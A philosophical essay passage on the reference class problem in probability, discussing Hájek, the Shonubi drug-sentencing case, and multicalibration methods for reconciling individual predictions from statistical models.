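Two of these theories depend fairly obviously on how we describe the case. The classical theory, which goes back to Laplace, counts equally possible outcomes, and the count changes with how finely we divide them. Carnap's logical theory measures how strongly evidence supports a statement, so the probability depends on the evidence and the language used to express it. The propensity and subjective theories look less dependent on the description, because both seem to apply directly to the single case.

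A propensity is a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. In Popper's version of the propensity theory, a coin that is tossed once and then melted down can have a propensity of one half to land heads on that toss. But each toss is an instance of many set-ups. "Tossing this coin" may have a propensity of one half to produce heads, while "tossing this coin from this height with this spin" may have one close to 0 or 1. We have to decide what counts as repeating a set-up before we can say what repeating it would produce, and that decision amounts to choosing a reference class.

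Some propensity theorists avoid choosing a reference class by making an event's propensity depend on the entire state of the world at the time. This gives each event a single probability, but nobody can repeat that state or look up how often the event has followed it. It is then unclear why the probability should guide anyone's expectations.

Subjectivists who require only that degrees of belief obey the probability axioms need no reference class, but they let the Xian owner give her lock a 0.09, 0.30 or 0.99 probability of being defective. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they offer so little guidance. A stricter subjectivist might also require beliefs to match known frequencies, but then the owner has to decide which frequencies to use. If she has to match known chances instead, she faces the same problem as the propensity theorist.

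Hájek concludes that a theory of probability informative enough to guide belief and action also needs a theory of which reference classes are right. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) uses this point against the philosopher Fuller, who proposed reading an individual's probability as a degree of belief instead of a propensity. Changing the interpretation doesn't settle which objective facts should constrain that probability.

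Thorn thinks sceptics about direct inference reach their conclusion too quickly. He says they typically describe the problem and stop there, and he traces Hájek's scepticism to peculiar features of Reichenbach's account. His criticism is partly fair, since a person with many candidate classes may still have good reasons to rank them, and the rule of the narrowest class ranks some of them. But that rule needs limits on what counts as a class, and the definition of probability doesn't supply them. Hájek therefore seems right that we need a further theory. His view that the prospects for one are "dim" is harder to establish, because partial theories already settle many cases.

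### What the probability is, and which one to use

Hájek distinguishes two reference class problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of a single event is, and the epistemological problem is which of the available probabilities a person should rely on.

He dissolves the metaphysical problem by treating conditional probability as basic, as Popper's axioms do. Every probability then has a condition, even if we don't state it. The probability of a defective lock is 0.09 given a Xian, and 0.30 given a Xian with power locks from the bad plant. Both statements are true, and there is no further fact about which is the lock's real probability. Similarly, someone who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, and neither figure is her real speed.

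One could object that some conditions are special. If no further property changes the rate at which one kind of atom decays, as Salmon thought possible, then that rate looks like each atom's own chance of decaying. Hájek can accept this, because the chance is still conditional on being an atom of that kind. For a lock that has already either failed or not, a condition that leaves out nothing relevant includes the state of the lock, so the probability is 0 or 1. The lock has a best class in that sense, but the owner can't use it until the mechanic has opened the door.

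Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. Suppose a new lock costs $40 and driving with a defective one would cost the owner $200 on average. If the probability of a defect is 0.30, she should expect to lose $60 by keeping the lock, so she should replace it. If the probability is 0.02, she should expect to lose $4, so she should keep it. The owner of a red Xian with power locks from the plant has both probabilities, and each is correct given its condition, but she still doesn't know whether to spend the $40.

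Carnap's principle of total evidence requires someone judging a single case to use the probability conditional on everything she knows, but nobody has recorded a frequency for cases that match all of that evidence, and the probability axioms don't determine the value.

### Charles Shonubi's earlier trips

In one American case, the choice of a comparison group made a difference of years to a man's prison sentence. In December 1991, customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Nigeria with 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. A jury convicted him for that trip, and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier ones. Under federal guidelines, the judge had to punish any heroin from those trips as severely as if the jury had convicted Shonubi of importing it, but nobody knew how much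 there had been.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), the final ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, lists the rival estimates. For the second and third rows below, the 427.4 grams from the last trip have to be added to the experts' figures for the other seven:

| Basis of the estimate | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Eight times the load from the last trip | 3,419 g |
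| Average load of 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers caught at the same airport | 3,452 g |
| Random draws from the loads of those 117 people | 75% probability of more than 3,140 g |
| Loads rising in equal steps from the smallest of the 117 | 1,930 g |
| The same, with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's own cautious estimate | 2,110 g |

Weinstein's estimate also depended on the standard of proof. He put the probability that Shonubi had carried heroin at 99% for the last trip, 95% for the one before, and five percentage points lower for each trip before that. Counting only the trips with a probability of at least 95% gave 752 grams, and a cut-off of 70% gave 1,964 grams.

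For a first offender, 400 to 700 grams meant 78 to 97 months in prison, and 3 to 10 kilograms meant 151 to 188 months. Weinstein first multiplied the last load, 427.4 grams, by eight and imposed 151 months. The appeals court sent the case back, requiring "specific evidence" of the amount, such as drug records, admissions or testimony. After a long hearing with statisticians, Weinstein settled on 1,000 to 3,000 grams. He added the increase for Shonubi's perjury that the appeals court had required, and again imposed 151 months. In 1997 the appeals court rejected that sentence too, and ordered a new one based only on the last load and the perjury.

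In 2001, the philosopher Mark Colyvan, the ecologist Helen Regan and the risk analyst Scott Ferson asked why Nigerian heroin swallowers at Kennedy Airport should be the right class for Shonubi. He was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors as a group import almost no heroin.

Thorn says in a footnote that his theory and Pollock's can handle the example. This is believable for the toll collectors. Shonubi belongs to a narrower class, toll collectors who swallow heroin before a flight, and we know their average load isn't close to zero. That defeats the figure for toll collectors in general. Nothing suggests a job at a toll booth changes how much heroin a smuggler swallows, so the figure for heroin swallowers would stand.

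The group of 117 has a more serious defect. Officers caught everyone in it, but they didn't catch Shonubi on his first seven trips. If heavier loads make smugglers easier to catch, then loads that get through are lighter on average. Smugglers may also start small and learn to swallow more. The earlier trips differ from the rest of the class in a way that could matter, like the car a salesman picked after testing the locks. A theory of direct inference can justify distrusting the 3,452 grams for this reason, but it doesn't determine whether the judge should replace it with 1,930 or 1,479.

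The 427.4 grams was also an estimate. A chemist had weighed the heroin in four randomly chosen balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Shonubi's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, explained that this was safer than reasoning from the other smugglers because random choice protects a sample from hidden differences, and no one had chosen the 117 smugglers or Shonubi's last trip at random. Shonubi had not objected to the chemist's estimate, and the court accepted it. The Second Circuit still cited the contrast between the two estimates in *United States v. Pauling* (2019).

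The court allowed that the other smugglers' records arguably gave "some basis for an estimate" of the weight carried on the seven trips, but it wanted evidence of Shonubi's own dealings before punishing him for conduct that no jury had considered. That requirement governs how a court may use a probability and doesn't settle which reference class is right.

*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes that courts choose classes by model selection, which covers statistical methods that typically favor models that fit the data and penalize complexity. This could work well for valuing a house, since many similar houses have sold and the court can check how well each grouping predicts their prices. It would have helped less in Shonubi's case, because nobody had weighed the loads that got past customs.

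### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, consider organizations that have many outcomes to check their predictions against. Their example is a hospital that uses a statistical model to predict which of thousands of patients will soon return, perhaps to decide who gets free visits from a nurse. If the choice of reference class makes each prediction somewhat arbitrary, two models might fit the records equally well but disagree about thousands of patients. Roth and Tolbert argue that a hospital with enough data never has to accept such disagreement.

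Their argument uses reference classes to test individual probabilities rather than to set them. Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein had introduced the method in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), which borrows a distinction from the statistician Philip Dawid. We can start from the rates in various groups and pick one for Alice, which raises Venn's problem. Or we can start from a model that gives everyone, including Alice, a probability, and use the groups to test the model. Nobody can observe Alice's own probability, but we can compare the average prediction for a large class with the share of its members who turn out to have the target property.

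A model is ε-consistent with a class if these two figures differ by at most ε. It is multicalibrated for a collection of classes, which may overlap, if it is ε-consistent with each of them. A hospital could require this for women, diabetics, people over seventy, and diabetic women over seventy, all at once.

Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a model can always be found. Whenever the average prediction for a class is off by more than ε, we shift all the predictions in that class to close the gap. If the class makes up a share μ of the population and the gap is Δ, the shift lowers the mean squared error by at least μΔ². The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. The data required grows slowly with the number of classes but quickly as the smallest class gets smaller.

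Two multicalibrated models can still disagree. Consider 1,000 cars of another make, 250 of each kind (all the figures are invented):

| Kind of car | Model 1 | Model 2 | Actual rate of bad locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, red | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Plant A, other colours | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Plant B, red | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Plant B, other colours | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both models give the correct average for each plant, 20% and 10%, and for red cars and other cars, 15% each. Yet they differ by 0.10 on every car. With ε set at 0.05, we can reconcile them as follows:

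1. Collect the cars for which Model 2 gives the higher number. There are 500. Model 1 predicts 75 bad locks among them and Model 2 predicts 125.
2. Compare this with the records, which show 115. Model 1's average is too low by 0.08, so raise its predictions for these cars by 0.08.
3. Do the same with the other 500 cars. Model 1 predicts 75 bad locks, Model 2 predicts 25, and the records show 35, so lower Model 1's predictions by 0.08.

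Model 1 now comes within 0.02 of Model 2 on every car, and its mean squared error has fallen from 0.125 to 0.119. The second step is the key one. Since 75 and 125 can't both be close to the truth, any set of records would have shown that at least one model was wrong.

With only four kinds of car, we could have looked up the four rates and ignored the models. We can't do this when we know hundreds of things about each case, because hardly any two cases are alike. But the cases on which two models disagree still form a large class, so we can test the models on them.

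Roth and Tolbert consider two fairly good models, with squared errors of at most 0.1. They calculate that making the models agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds of correction and at most 34,000 records. They leave out constant factors, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how much detail each one contains.

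*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) applies the method to estimates of how a treatment's effect varies between people, and describes it as a practical solution to the reference class problem. That description goes further than the theorem, which guarantees only that the models people have thought of will be brought into agreement, with improvements in accuracy along the way. If both models had given every car a 0.15 probability, they would never have disagreed, and the procedure would not have changed them. Someone would have had to build a better third model to reveal their errors.

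*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that calibrated models may still conflict, and recommends checking for this especially when the people a model is used on differ from those in its training data. In *Observational Multiplicity* (2025), George, Needell and Ustun study another source of arbitrariness. The records show only whether each patient returned, not the patient's probability of returning. If a few of these outcomes had gone the other way by chance, the same method would have given the next patient a different number. The paper proposes a measure of how far each prediction could move for this reason. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), much of the research on conflicting models recommends combining them. This produces a single number but doesn't show that any of the models was right about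 a particular patient.

### Alfred and Emily

Roth and Tolbert concede that their method can't solve the individual problem. If two models agree to within 0.05 on 95% of 10,000 patients, as many as 500 patients may still have two quite different predictions, and any given patient could be one of them.

A rodeo example illustrates the individual problem. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The probability that he didn't pay seems to be 0.99 if he is classed with everyone who attended, 0.10 if he is classed with the former scouts, and 0.33 if he is classed with the Canadians.

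These figures imply that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did would be 11 different people, but only 10 people paid. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would return, and scale wouldn't help, because a class with one member is too small to test any model.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) raises a similar problem about risk scores. Writers on algorithmic fairness often say that a score "means the same thing" for members of different groups if the model is calibrated within each group. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The model is calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't determine what an 8 means for Emily.

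Hu adds that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we could form a group of the people it gets wrong. Emily needn't worry about that group, because nobody could identify its members without knowing the outcomes. It resembles the gerrymandered class that made Eric's hepatitis look almost impossible. But anyone can see that the figures for women apply to her. The rule of the narrowest class would give her 70%, and so would a model calibrated on people like her with the same score. Hu replies to Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein that checking more groups may improve the predictions, but real people have further features that no one has checked.

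Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that even supposedly objective probabilities depend on a model. On this view, every probability comes from a method that uses some features of a case and ignores the rest. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably based this figure on statistics for women with a particular mutation, but other doctors might have used a different category. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur, so calibrated predictions indicate how many events to expect but not which ones.

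This is enough to make them useful over many cases. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one costs 3. If p is the probability of rain, the expected cost is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so we should carry it when p is above 0.25. If it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on, no other cut-off gives a lower total cost. (A forecaster who announced the average rate of rain every morning would be calibrated too, but much less helpful.)

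An insurer with 10,000 customers needs only the right total, and Thorn's accuracy theorems are also about totals, so a person with one car may doubt that they give her a reason to accept the probability assigned to her. But she also relies on forecasts of rain, illness and much else throughout her life. Höltgen shows that if we pool calibrated predictions from several methods, most large selections from the pool are roughly calibrated too. Someone who always follows such predictions will therefore usually do well overall, provided that her selection is typical and her decisions have similar stakes. The second condition may fail for a decision about major surgery, which she may face only once and which may matter more to her than all her decisions about whether to carry an umbrella.

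For that decision, multicalibration gives her a different reason. If the model gives the right average for every large class she can name that includes her, none of those classes shows that her number is too high or too low. This is good evidence for the number, but not proof. Model 1, for example, was right on average about red cars and about cars from plant A, but it gave red cars from plant A a 20% rate when the true rate was 12%. So she has reason to use the number as a default, and to drop it if she learns something relevant that the model left out.

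A defendant has much less reason to accept an average. If a court had sentenced all 117 smugglers as though each had carried 432 grams, the total weight of heroin would have been almost exactly right. But anyone who had carried 100 grams would have served extra time for heroin that somebody else had carried.
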